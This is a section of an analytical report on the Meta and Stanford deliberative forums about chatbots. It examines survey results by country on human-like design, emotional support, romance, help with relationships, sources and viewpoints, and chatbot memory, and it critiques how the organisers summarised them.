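The organisers asked about human-likeness in three ways. The first was a plain question, whether chatbots should be designed to be human-like, on a scale from "not humanlike" to "humanlike". The other two were proposals to make chatbots "as humanlike as possible", one even if the user is not informed and one if the user is informed. These are the percentages in favour before and after the discussions:

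| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like (plain question) | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |

The two proposals differ only in whether the user is informed, which made a difference of 33 points in the United States and 40 to 43 points in the other countries. Opposition to the version without this condition ranged from 64% in Brazil to 79% in Germany. Every participant rated both versions, which may have exaggerated the contrast by drawing attention to the condition missing from the first, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most participants objected to a chatbot that people might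 mistake for a person, but many of them had no objection to the same chatbot if users knew it was a chatbot.

Spain was the only one of the four countries where a majority wanted human-like chatbots. Brazilians leaned in favor (48% to 34%), Americans were almost evenly divided (43% to 39%), and Germans leaned against (40% to 45%).

The informed version got more support than the plain question, by 18 points in Germany, 15 in Brazil and about 8 in Spain and the United States. This is odd, because someone who wants chatbots to be "as humanlike as possible" should also want them to be human-like. Perhaps some participants assumed that users might not be informed, since the plain question left this out. The format may also have mattered, because the plain question offered "not humanlike" as a separate position, while participants only had to support or oppose each proposal.

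Spain's 16-point rise on the plain question is the largest change in the table. The share who wanted chatbots that were not human-like fell by 7.9 points, the share in the middle by 2.4 and the share who didn't know by 5.7. The rise is a net figure, so the share of Spanish participants who changed their minds was probably higher than the 16% Chang and colleagues report, since some may have moved in the opposite direction. The published tables for the control group leave out the plain question, but on the informed version the Spanish participants' average rating rose by 0.70 more than the control group's, a statistically significant difference. The forum therefore probably made its Spanish participants friendlier to human-like chatbots.

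The American result is much less certain. The majority was only 51.7%, and the average rating rose by 0.40 in the control group, which had no discussion, compared with 0.10 among participants.

In Meta's summary, Broxmeyer reports that a majority of participants believed chatbots "can be human-like as long as people are informed". This is true of all four countries, but participants rated whether companies *should* make chatbots as human-like as possible, not whether they may. Some of those who said no might still have agreed that companies may do it, so the summary, if anything, understates how many people would tolerate such chatbots. It also omits the proposals on emotional support and romance, some of which received less support.

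### Reading feelings and drawing them out

Two proposals dealt with emotions. One would let chatbots use a person's emotional cues to help direct the conversation. The other would let them use "conversational tactics" to get people to express their "deepest thoughts and feelings". In both, the stated purpose was to offer the greatest potential support, and both applied only if the user was informed. Support before and after the discussions was:

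| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emotional cues | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Use tactics to draw out feelings | 63.6 → 71.2 | 55.5 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 66.3 | 56.9 → 56.4 |

Majorities in all four countries supported chatbots reading users' emotional cues and drawing out their feelings. Support for reading cues was highest in Germany, where 13% opposed it. Support for drawing out feelings was lowest there, though only by a fraction of a point, and 32% of Germans opposed it.

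Chang and colleagues write that the second proposal had less support than the first in all four countries. But in their table, the second was about three points ahead in Brazil and also had the higher average rating there. It was behind by three points in Spain and five in the United States. So most of the evidence that people distinguish reading feelings from eliciting them comes from Germany, where the gap was 20 points.

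Chang and colleagues don't report the arguments behind these answers, so any explanation is a guess. Participants may have seen reading cues as passive, because a person who types an angry message has already shown the anger, and a listener who ignored it would seem obtuse. Drawing out someone's deepest feelings means getting them to reveal something they had not offered, and the word "tactics" makes it sound like manipulation. What people confess also becomes information that a company holds, and the Germans were the most guarded of the four groups about personal data. But privacy can't fully explain the answers, because Germans were very willing to let a chatbot read moods, which also involves collecting sensitive information. Participants also answered in their own languages, and the German for "conversational tactics" may have sounded worse than the Portuguese.

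The wording of the proposals favoured approval. Participants never rated other ways a company could use the same techniques, such as keeping people talking for longer or finding out what to sell them. They also did not rate a version in which the user is not informed, so it is impossible to tell how much of their support depended on that condition, whereas this is possible for human-like design.

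In two countries, Germany and Spain, the discussions appear to have raised support for chatbots reading cues. The average rating in each rose by about 0.6 points more among participants than in the control group. In Brazil, it rose by about as much among participants (0.48) as in the control group (0.49). For chatbots drawing out feelings, the difference between participants and the control group was not significant in any of the four countries.

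Participants look more enthusiastic in these results than in the conclusion of the same document, where Chang and colleagues write that they were skeptical about AI replacing human interaction and had mixed opinions about AI in mental health support. Both can be true, because neither proposal mentions mental health, and "support" could mean anything from calming an annoyed customer to helping someone through a bereavement.

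After the discussions, 39% of Germans, 46% of Americans, 49% of Brazilians and 54% of Spaniards agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots. Germans were the least likely to agree, although they were the most in favour of chatbots that respond to emotional cues. In Germany and the United States, no other statement about AI on the survey's list had less agreement, even though agreement had risen during the forum by 7.6 points in Germany and 5.7 in the United States.

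### Romance with a chatbot

Three proposals concerned romantic relationships, or included them by implication. This table has the percentages for and against after the discussions:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78.2 / 9.5 | 77.8 / 9.1 | 76.6 / 10.0 | 72.8 / 13.2 |
| If informed, users can use chatbots in any way they like, including romantic relationships | 37.7 / 45.7 | 37.2 / 50.5 | 37.2 / 47.4 | 36.6 / 42.6 |
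| Informed or not, users can interact with chatbots in any way they desire within legal bounds | 63.7 / 22.7 | 47.3 / 32.4 | 47.5 / 30.8 | 41.8 / 37.4 |

Limiting chatbots to friendship was among the most popular ideas of the whole forum. The proposal both accepted friendly companionship and set a limit on it, so someone who dislikes any companionship with a machine could still have supported it as the stricter of the available options. The organisers never asked whether chatbots should be companions at all, so the result doesn't establish that participants approved of chatbots as friends.

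Opponents of the proposal to explicitly allow romance outnumbered supporters in every country, but they were a majority only in Germany, where they made up just over half. Chang and colleagues write that at least 45% opposed it in each country, but opposition in the United States was 42.6% in their table. The statement doesn't match the first survey either, in which 47.4% of Americans but only 43.8% of Brazilians were opposed.

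Some participants must have supported both training chatbots to avoid romance and letting informed users have romantic relationships with them. In Brazil, support for the two proposals adds up to 115.9%, so at least 15.9% of participants supported both. The minimum is 15% in Germany, 14% in Spain and 9% in the United States. A few of these people may have agreed with any proposal they were shown, but it is reasonable to hold both views, since the first proposal is about how a company trains its product and the second is about what an adult may do. Someone can think that Meta's assistant should turn down romantic advances without wanting to stop anyone from using a different chatbot that doesn't.

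After the discussions, support for allowing romance was within about a point of 37% in all four countries, whereas it had differed more before. German support rose from 25.7% to 37.2% while opposition stayed at about 50%, so the net gain came from people who had been in the middle or hadn't known what to think. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the forum. Support among the German participants started well below that of the control group, and if that was partly due to chance in who took part, some of the rise may only be a return to normal. In Spain, support rose by seven points among participants and by about as much in the control group. Despite the similar national totals, support differed widely between men and women and between age groups in some of the countries.

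The Behavioral Insights Team reported that, in the conversations it studied, participants in Spain and Brazil "felt strongly against" romantic relationships between people and chatbots. But neither country stood out for its opposition in the survey. Brazil had the highest average rating of the four countries on the proposal to allow romance (4.70 out of 10), and Germany had the lowest (4.31). Brazil also had the most support for limiting chatbots to friendship, which is more consistent with the team's report, but its lead over Germany was less than half a point.

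Both sources could be right, because conversations and questionnaires measure different things. A few people who object strongly can dominate a discussion while others who don't mind keep quiet, particularly on an embarrassing subject. Confidential questionnaires avoid that problem. The Behavioral Insights Team doesn't give the size of its sample or the number of people who spoke against romance. The survey is much better evidence of how many participants objected.

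Later surveys suggest that attitudes to AI romance differ greatly by age. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies, including the United States and Germany. Almost half of young adults expected AI romantic companionship to make people happier over the next decade by giving emotional support, compared with only a quarter of people aged 55 and over. People who expect this benefit may not want to permit AI romance, but if opinions about permission follow a similar pattern, a national figure such as 37% is a poor guide to the views of the people most likely to try it.

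None of the proposals on romance or emotional support treats children or vulnerable adults separately, and all the participants were adults. However, Meta wrote in 2026 that participants had stressed the importance of considering vulnerable users and that this had informed its product strategy. It did not describe what it changed.

### Why the broader freedom was more popular

The third proposal in the table was more popular than the romance proposal in every country, by 5 points in the United States, 10 in Germany and Spain, and 26 in Brazil. At least a quarter of the Brazilian participants therefore supported the third proposal but not the romance proposal. This is puzzling because romance with a chatbot is presumably legal in all four countries, so the general freedom in the third proposal includes the romance that participants had rejected. The third proposal also drops the condition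 that users be informed, which had raised support for human-like design by at least 33 points, so it should have been the less popular of the two.

The mention of romance is the most likely reason, since people often approve of a freedom in general but dislike a particular use of it. A participant reading the third proposal could have thought of homework or recipes rather than romance.

The phrase "within legal bounds" may also have helped. It sounds like a safeguard, while "in any way they like" sets no limit. It does make the third proposal narrower in this respect, since it rules out using a chatbot to commit a crime. The verbs also differ. Under the romance proposal, users should be "able to use" chatbots in these ways, which suggests that companies would have to provide for it. Under the other, they should be "allowed to interact" with them, which only requires that nobody stop them.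 Participants who thought that companies shouldn't build romantic chatbots, but that people's private conversations were their own business, could have rejected the romance proposal and supported the other without contradicting themselves.

The forum can't show which of these reasons mattered most, because the two proposals differ in all of these ways. To find out, the organisers would have had to change one phrase at a time, for instance by showing half the participants the romance proposal without the words "including romantic relationships".

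Before the forum, German participants rated the proposal to allow unlimited use an average of 2.15 points higher than the romance proposal. Afterwards, the gap was only 1.05 points. In the German control group, it shrank much less, from 1.28 to 1.02. The participants became more tolerant of romance and less keen on unlimited use, perhaps because the discussions made them notice that the two proposals overlap. The change may also be due to chance, because their first rating of the romance proposal was so unusual. Among Brazilian participants, the gap remained almost as large as before, ending at 1.93 points.

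Chang and colleagues, however, conclude that most participants preferred chatbots to have boundaries in their relationships with users, because the third proposal failed to reach a majority outside Brazil. That doesn't follow, since more people supported the proposal than opposed it in Germany, Spain and the United States, and the rest were in the middle or didn't know. The high support for limiting chatbots to friendship is better evidence that people want boundaries, because in that case participants were asked about a boundary.

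### Helping people with their relationships

A chatbot can also take part in a relationship between two people, by suggesting what to say or by writing the messages. The last three questions were about this, and here the person who might be left in the dark is not the user but someone on the other end. Two of them were proposals to let people use chatbots to "enable their relationships with other humans", one without the other person knowing and one only if the other person knows. The third asked participants to place themselves on a scale between the two positions. The percentages after the discussions were:

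| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, without the other person knowing | 29.0 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 25.9 |
| In favour, only if the other person knows | 57.3 | 61.6 | 54.4 | 52.1 |
| On the scale: only if the other person knows | 64.5 | 69.9 | 71.1 | 63.1 |

Majorities in all four countries opposed chatbots helping a user without the other person's knowledge, from 52% in Brazil to 67% in Spain, making this one of the forum's least popular ideas. Majorities in all four supported such help if the other person knew about it, though only narrowly in the United States. Whether the other person knew made a difference of 26 points in the United States and 43 in Germany. The objection to being fooled therefore also applies to people who never chose to use a chatbot.

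More people chose the open side of the scale than supported open help as a proposal, with the largest difference in Spain (17 points). Some participants may have disliked the idea of chatbots helping with relationships but preferred openness if it was going to happen anyway. The scale had no suitable answer for them, so its results shouldn't be read as support for such chatbots.

Chang and colleagues treat all three questions as being about romance and conclude that participants were not opposed to such help in romantic relationships. But the wording they print refers to relationships with other humans in general, which would include a message to an estranged brother or a difficult colleague. "Enable" is also vague. Chang and colleagues give relationship advice as an example, but few people would think they had to tell a date that they had asked a friend, or a book, for advice. The strength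 of the opposition suggests that many participants were picturing something closer to ghostwriting, where one person falls for words that a machine wrote.

Brazilians were the most tolerant of secret help at first, with 35% in favour. Their support then fell by six percentage points, and their average rating fell by 0.45 while the control group's rose by 0.28. This difference of 0.73 is statistically significant, so the forum probably made them more critical of secret help.

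### What the 2024 forum adds

Meta and Stanford returned to some of these subjects in an October 2024 forum about AI agents, which Chang and colleagues describe as AI that can perform actions on a user's behalf. The 887 participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL, they supported human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute adds that they preferred people to be informed when an AI detects certain emotional cues and responds in human-like ways. They also found it more acceptable for agents to help with real-life relationships if the other person was informed.

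The pattern resembles the one from 2023, which is some reason to think it isn't limited to the first four countries. The comparison is loose, though, because the countries, technology and proposals were all different, and these summaries give no percentages for the human-likeness results. They also report no findings about romance with AI. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* leaves out human-likeness as well and lists only findings on personalisation and adapting agents to local cultures.

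In 2023, agreement that AI would make people feel less lonely rose in Germany, Spain and the United States and stayed flat in Brazil. Opinion may have moved the other way during the 2024 discussions, as the Freeman Spogli Institute names "people will feel less lonely with AI" among the statements that lost approval.

In April 2025, Social Media Today reported the 2023 forum's results on chatbots as romantic partners and described the Stanford survey as "recent". The article covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who took part in the 2023 forum, although the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists it among the media coverage of the 2024 forum.

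## Sources and viewpoints in a chatbot's advice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much alcohol is safe to drink. The health agency in the user's country advises no more than one drink a day, while an international body advises drinking none. To answer, the chatbot needs a source for facts such as how much one drink a day raises the risk of cancer. The answer also depends on a viewpoint, because no study can settle whether a small risk is worth the pleasure of a glass of wine. The two bodies may have read the same studies and still disagree, perhaps because one cares only about preventing disease and the other thinks people will ignore advice not to drink at all.

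The forum had three proposals about sources and seven about viewpoints, though one of the seven was about what chatbots should cite. Most of the viewpoint proposals were about whose perspective chatbots should use when they "provide the tradeoffs" (the pros and cons) on a topic.

### Where the facts come from

According to the source proposals, chatbots should:

- cite only peer-reviewed science (research that other experts checked before publication) or discussions in major press outlets
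- take their information primarily from globally recognised authoritative sources, such as the World Health Organization (WHO)
- take their information primarily from national organisations in the user's country

These are the percentages in favour before and after the discussions, which Chang and colleagues round to whole numbers:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
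| Peer-reviewed science or major press | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
| Global bodies | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
| National organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |

By the end of the forum, majorities in all four countries supported all three proposals. Chang and colleagues write that national organisations got "slightly less support" than the other sources everywhere except Brazil. That description fits the United States, where the gap was 6 points, but not Germany, where it was 33.

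Support for national organisations rose most in the United States (11.3 percentage points) and Germany (8.9), turning a minority into a majority in both countries. This proposal also had Germany's largest difference in differences, +1.01 on the 11-point scale. About half of that difference came from the control group, whose average fell by 0.53 while the participants' rose by 0.48. The German participants had also started well below the control group, so the forum probably made them friendlier to national sources, but by less than a full point. The American participants' average rose by almost as much (0.43), but the difference in differences was not statistically significant.

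The wording makes the proposals hard to compare. Few people would object to a source described as "authoritative", but the proposal on national organisations had no such adjective. The proposal on science and the press combines two kinds of source that many people trust very differently. Taken literally, it would also stop the chatbot from citing either body's advice on alcohol, because official guidelines are neither journal articles nor journalism. The chatbot could still cite a newspaper column about the guidelines. Participants probably had something looser in mind, such as using reliable sources instead of random websites.

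The Behavioral Insights Team found widespread agreement in the conversations that chatbots should cite their sources. The survey can't confirm this, because the proposal on science and the press covers only what a chatbot should cite when it does cite something.

### Viewpoints and the human-rights limit

Two of the viewpoint proposals would have chatbots use the perspectives of the user's national or local organisations "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". Two others would have chatbots use the same organisations' perspectives unless these are inconsistent with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups. The table gives the percentages in favour of all seven proposals, before and after:

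| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, even if this conflicts with local or national views | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |
| National, regardless of human rights records | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
| National, with the human-rights limit | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
| Local, regardless of human rights records | 45.8 → 45.9 | 24.9 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 29.2 | 32.5 → 40.5 |
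| Local, with the human-rights limit | 58.3 → 56.7 | 57.1 → 68.0 | 54.5 → 64.2 | 50.2 → 63.3 |
| From "the country in which they were created" | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |
| Cite local media and national guidance, even against the chatbot maker's values | 66.6 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 68.8 → 75.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 |

After the discussions, the proposals for local and national views each had majority support in every country when they included the human-rights limit, but in no country when they didn't. Chang and colleagues don't publish the share of participants who opposed these proposals, so the lack of a majority doesn't necessarily mean that participants rejected them. In Brazil and the United States, both versions without the limit averaged slightly above the middle of the rating scale.

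Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared less about whether an organisation was local, national or international than about whether it respected human rights and marginalised groups. The evidence is strong for local and national organisations. Replacing one with the other changed support by about five points at most. Limiting the organisations to those that respect human rights and marginalised groups raised support by 11 to 18 points in Brazil, 23 to 24 in the United States, 34 to 35 in Spain and 40 to 41 in Germany.

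Participants did not rate using international organisations' views with a human-rights limit, or regardless of the organisations' human-rights records. The international proposal they did rate does not mention human rights, and it beat national views "regardless" of human rights by 16 to 33 points. Participants may have assumed that international organisations respect human rights, or may have trusted them more.

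Support for another proposal further complicates the conclusion. The proposal that chatbots should cite local media and national guidance, even against the maker's values, has no human-rights limit either, yet it won between 62% and 75% support. It also had majorities in every country before the discussions. A company's values might include protecting groups that a government's guidance marginalises, so this proposal could lead to the outcome that participants seemed to reject. But its wording is much gentler. The full version opens with a benefit, "to ensure information is culturally relevant", which the results table leaves out. So participants objected when a proposal stated outright that chatbots would ignore human rights, but didn't insist on a human-rights limit whenever one was missing.

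The versions with and without the limit are also not exact opposites, because one concerns an organisation's *record* and the other the *perspective* it offers. A health ministry in a repressive state, for example, can give good advice about alcohol. Someone who thinks chatbots should judge the advice and not the adviser could support both versions, but someone who objects to using such a ministry at all would need a stricter proposal than any on the list.

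For many questions, the limit would make no difference. Neither having one drink a day nor abstaining violates anybody's rights, so a chatbot that followed the limit would still have to choose between the two bodies' advice or present both. Where rights are at stake, somebody has to decide which views are inconsistent with them. The Behavioral Insights Team reports that many groups treated respect for human rights as a baseline but struggled with how much ideas vary between cultures and with what counts as "widely accepted". These groups acknowledged that this makes it hard to impose universal standards on chatbots' answers.

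In Germany, Spain and the United States, the most popular of the seven proposals was that a chatbot should cite local media and national guidance even when they conflict with its maker's values. Of the seven, it also most directly limits a company's influence over its own chatbot. Neither Broxmeyer's summary for Meta nor Meta's 2026 account of how it used the results lists a finding on sources or viewpoints.

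### "The country in which they were created"

Chang and colleagues write that only the two proposals without regard for human rights did not win a majority in every country. But a third proposal, that chatbots provide the tradeoffs on a topic "from the country in which they were created", also fell short in Spain, where 47.9% supported it. In Brazil, it won 77.4%, more than any other viewpoint proposal in any country.

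It is unclear what "they" refers to. It most naturally means the chatbots. Under the proposal, ChatGPT and Meta's assistant would then give everyone American viewpoints, so a Brazilian who asked about alcohol would hear how Americans weigh the risks. But "they" could also refer to the tradeoffs, in which case the arguments should come from wherever the debate arose. A Brazilian participant who took it to mean the chatbots may have been picturing one made in Brazil.

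Support for the proposal was 20 points higher in Brazil than in the United States. If everyone had been thinking of American chatbots, support should have been highest in the United States, where people would have heard their own country's views. Brazilians may have been happy to hear American views, but it seems more likely that many of them read the proposal as a call for Brazilian ones. Their average rating barely changed after the discussions, from 7.70 to 7.73. The Brazilian control group also rated the proposal highly, at 7.22 and then 7.34, so the result isn't peculiar to the people who attended.

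Hewitt and colleagues reprint the same ambiguous English wording. In Portuguese and Spanish, the ending of the word for "created" can depend on the noun it describes, so the translators may have had to choose one meaning. Chang and colleagues publish only the English wording. Without the translations, the 77.4% can't be used as evidence for or against local viewpoints.

### Was Brazil an outlier?

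According to the Behavioral Insights Team, a common position in the conversations was that chatbots should prioritise international sources on universal or widely accepted matters, such as respect for human rights, and add local perspectives for nuance. The team calls Brazil "an outlier" because participants there stressed that local perspectives were critical.

The tables mostly don't show this. After the discussions, Brazil had the lowest support of the four countries for local views and for national views, each with the human-rights limit, and for citing local guidance that goes against the maker's values. Brazil and Germany were practically tied for the highest support for international views that conflict with local ones, and Brazil gave these views the highest average rating (6.77).

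Some results do fit the team's description. In Brazil, 69% of participants supported national organisations as a source of information, a higher share than in the other countries, though 77% supported global bodies. Brazilians were also the most willing to use local and national views regardless of human rights records. Their support for international viewpoints fell by 7.6 points during the forum. Their average rating of these viewpoints fell by 0.72, compared with 0.17 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. In Spain, opinion moved significantly towards international viewpoints. The team may therefore have heard the arguments that moved Brazilians away from international views, even though most Brazilians still approved of such views at the end.

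Brazil was more clearly an outlier on human rights. Before the discussions, support there for national views was almost the same without the limit (53.5%) as with it (53.4%). Afterwards, the gap was almost 18 points, still smaller than in any other country. Brazilian participants' average for the version without the limit fell sharply, but the change did not differ significantly from the control group's.

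### Rating is not choosing

Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could approve of two that pull in opposite directions. A chatbot can't take its information *primarily* from global bodies and also *primarily* from national organisations. Yet many participants must have supported both, because support for the two adds up to more than 100% in every country. The same is true of international viewpoints that conflict with local ones and local guidance that contradicts the maker's values. These are the smallest possible shares of participants who supported both proposals in each pair, in percent:

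| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global bodies and national organisations, each as the primary source | 46 | 35 | 44 | 24 |
| International views despite local conflict, and local guidance against the maker's values | 25 | 34 | 30 | 19 |

One possible cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. A few results are consistent with this. American participants who had used chatbots were slightly more in favour of all three kinds of source than those who hadn't, which suggests general goodwill towards chatbots more than a preference between sources. After the discussions, Germans with the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate needed for most university courses, agreed less with most proposals than those who had attended a Hauptschule, a more basic type of secondary school. This may mean that the Abitur group was less inclined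 to say yes, whatever the proposal. But only about 26 German participants had a Hauptschule education.

Acquiescence can't explain everything, because participants didn't support every proposal. Only 27% of Germans, for example, supported local views regardless of human rights records. Approving of both proposals in a pair can also be sensible. Some participants may have taken "primarily" to mean "often", or thought of a national agency with a worldwide reputation, which would count as both kinds of source.

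If respondents' tendency to agree inflated the ratings, it probably raised both versions of a proposal by similar amounts. The 40-point difference that the human-rights limit made in Germany is therefore more trustworthy than the 70% support for national views with the limit. Comparisons between countries are riskier, since people in one country may agree more readily than people in another.

The two proposals in the table's second pair are compatible, since one sets international views against local ones and the other sets local guidance against the company. Someone could support both because they want international bodies to come first, national ones second and the company last. Someone else could support both because they want the chatbot to present both outside views and leave out the company's. In the alcohol example, both people would approve of a chatbot that includes the international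 body's advice despite the national agency's objections, and both would want it to cite the national agency even if the company disagreed. But they would disagree about what the chatbot should recommend to a user who wanted a single answer. The ratings don't show which of them more participants would side with.

On average, participants in all four countries rated global bodies above national organisations as sources of information, by 1.83 points in Germany but only 0.29 in the United States. For viewpoints, they rated national organisations with the human-rights limit above international ones everywhere except Brazil, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. These averages are a rough guide to priorities, but taken at face value they suggest that participants in the other three countries preferred information from global bodies such as the WHO and viewpoints from national organisations. A Spanish participant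 quoted by the Behavioral Insights Team wanted something similar, with information mainly from international organisations but "adapted to the local level". The comparison of viewpoints is uneven, though, because the international proposal mentioned a conflict with local views, while the national one didn't mention a conflict with international views.

Chang and colleagues write in their conclusion that participants agreed "context matters" in choosing between local and international perspectives. None of the ten proposals covered context or required a choice between the two. The organisers could have shown participants two answers to the same question, one following a local body and one following an international body, and asked which they preferred. They could also have used a scale between two positions, as they did when asking whether chatbots may secretly help with relationships.

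### Tailoring answers to a culture

The 2024 forum came closer to a direct comparison. Stanford CDDRL and Meta both report that its participants supported AI agents tailored to a culture or region more than standardised ones. Neither summary gives percentages or mentions a human-rights limit. A culturally tailored chatbot also doesn't have to defer to national organisations, since it could adapt its examples and manners to a country and still repeat the WHO's advice.

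A further forum in November 2025, with 503 participants from India and the United States, produced the same preference. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants wanted agents to tailor their answers using what users tell them directly, not guesses from location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* likewise describes a preference for asking users about their norms over making assumptions. A chatbot could do this by asking the user which guidance on alcohol they want, but it would first have to tell them that the two bodies disagree.

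## Use of past conversations and online activity

Six of the forum's proposals were about what information a chatbot may use to learn about a person. Three concerned past conversations, two concerned the person's online activity, and one would have chatbots prioritise standardised responses that use no personal data.

A chatbot can usually refer back to what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation, and memory extends this to previous conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT, defines memory as a mechanism for retaining and recalling information from past conversations so that later ones are more personal and coherent. If someone mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in May, a chatbot with memory could leave out the almonds without a reminder.

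A chatbot that draws on online activity could leave them out even if the user had never told it about the allergy, because the user had been reading about allergies elsewhere. Using online activity is a bigger step than using past conversations under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) applies to chatbots. The theory holds that privacy is violated when personal information flows beyond the social context in which it belongs. A chatbot's memory of past conversations can also violate privacy in this way. Most users wrongly assume that what they disclose stays within a single chat, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

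The forum's wording left both practices vague. "Online activity" could mean likes and posts in a company's own apps or browsing across the whole web. The proposals on memory would let chatbots use past conversations "to offer the best user experience", but don't specify whether this means only remembering things for the same user or also training the model that serves everyone. Verdict, a trade publication, reported that participants had supported using conversations to train the chatbot, but the proposals don't mention training. Users may well want memory or training but not both. The simulation of ChatGPT's 2024 interface in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had separate settings for the two.

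### Notice, permission and deletion

The proposals included three safeguards: notice, permission, and access and deletion. A company can offer any of these without the others. Notice tells people what a chatbot does with their data, but if they dislike it, their only choice may be to stop using the chatbot. Permission means the chatbot can't use the data until they agree. Access and deletion let people see the record and remove it, though perhaps only after the chatbot has used it. In the allergy example, a chatbot could tell the user it will remember the allergy, ask whether it may, or let the user erase it later.

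The organisers asked about chatbots using past conversations if users were notified and could delete them, and about chatbots using online activity if users gave permission. They didn't ask whether a chatbot should need permission to remember a conversation, or whether people should be able to delete a record of their online activity, so the results can't show which safeguard participants valued most.

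Deleting chat history may also remove less than users expect. The proposal would let users "access and delete their chat history", but a chatbot's memory can be a condensed profile stored separately from the conversations. Deleting the March conversation would not necessarily delete a note about the allergy. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, points out that the usual controls are limited when memory is on by default and the system stores more than users can see. It recommends that the system show a short notice whenever it stores something, stating the purpose and how long the information will be kept, and get consent for riskier categories. The forum's proposals did not separate riskier categories from others, so participants gave a single answer that covered both cake recipes and medical diagnoses.

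### Support for chatbot memory

These are the percentages in favour of using past conversations, before and after the discussions, from Chang and colleagues:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| If the user is informed | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
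| If the user is informed and can access and delete their chat history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |

Before the discussions, more people supported than opposed chatbots remembering past conversations without telling users in Spain and the United States, and Brazil was almost evenly divided. Afterwards, opponents outnumbered supporters in all four countries, with opposition ranging from 47% in Spain to 62% in Germany. Telling users about the memory alone made a difference of 41 to 50 percentage points, compared with 24 to 43 before the discussions. The share who agreed that chatbots' need for personal information raises concerns about privacy and data security also rose in every country, most in Germany (from 59% to 69%).

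Before the discussions, adding access and deletion to notice changed support by only −0.6 to +1.5 points. Afterwards, it raised support by 3 to 7 points. In average ratings, the advantage of the version with access and deletion grew by 0.3 to 0.5 points in each country. In the control group, that advantage shrank in every country except Spain. Chang and colleagues don't test this comparison for significance, but it suggests that participants in the other three countries learned from the forum to distinguish being told about a record of their activity from having control over it.

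People may like being able to delete things because it lets them be more open with a chatbot. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a later study of chatbots used for emotional support, 116 participants (about a third) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, allow deeper and more honest disclosure. If so, deletion also benefits the company, because people tell the chatbot more when they expect to be able to erase the conversation.

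Support for memory without notice fell most among Brazilians aged 18 to 24. They had been much more willing than older Brazilians to accept it, but their support fell by about 30 points, to the same level as among people aged 55 and over. They made up about a sixth of the Brazilian participants, so they would account for four or five of the 11 points by which national support fell. The size of their change is very uncertain, however, because the group included only about 52 people.

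In all four countries, people who had used chatbots were more in favour of memory than those who hadn't. Since the forum attracted unusually many chatbot users, its figures probably overstate public support. The overstatement is unlikely to be large, because Chang and colleagues describe the gap between users and non-users as slight in three of the countries, though they give no size for it in Germany.

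### How much of the change came from the forum

The difference in differences shows which of these changes went beyond those in the control group. An asterisk marks the statistically significant results, in points on the 11-point scale:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
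| Informed, with access and deletion | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

In Brazil, Spain and the United States, there is good evidence that the forum turned people against chatbot memory without notice. Brazil, the example used above to explain the method, had the largest drop. In Spain and the United States, the ratings of participants and the control group started within 0.03 points of each other, so an initial difference can't explain the later gap. But the American control group's rating also fell, by 0.37 points compared with 0.97 among participants, so more than a third of the participants' drop might have happened without the forum. In Germany, the control group's rating fell by half as much as the participants', and the remaining difference is not significant.

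On whether chatbots should remember past conversations if users are told, the forum had a significant effect only in Spain. Nearly half of that effect came from an unexplained fall of 0.40 in the control group. The Spanish participants' own rise of 0.49 is a safer estimate of the forum's effect.

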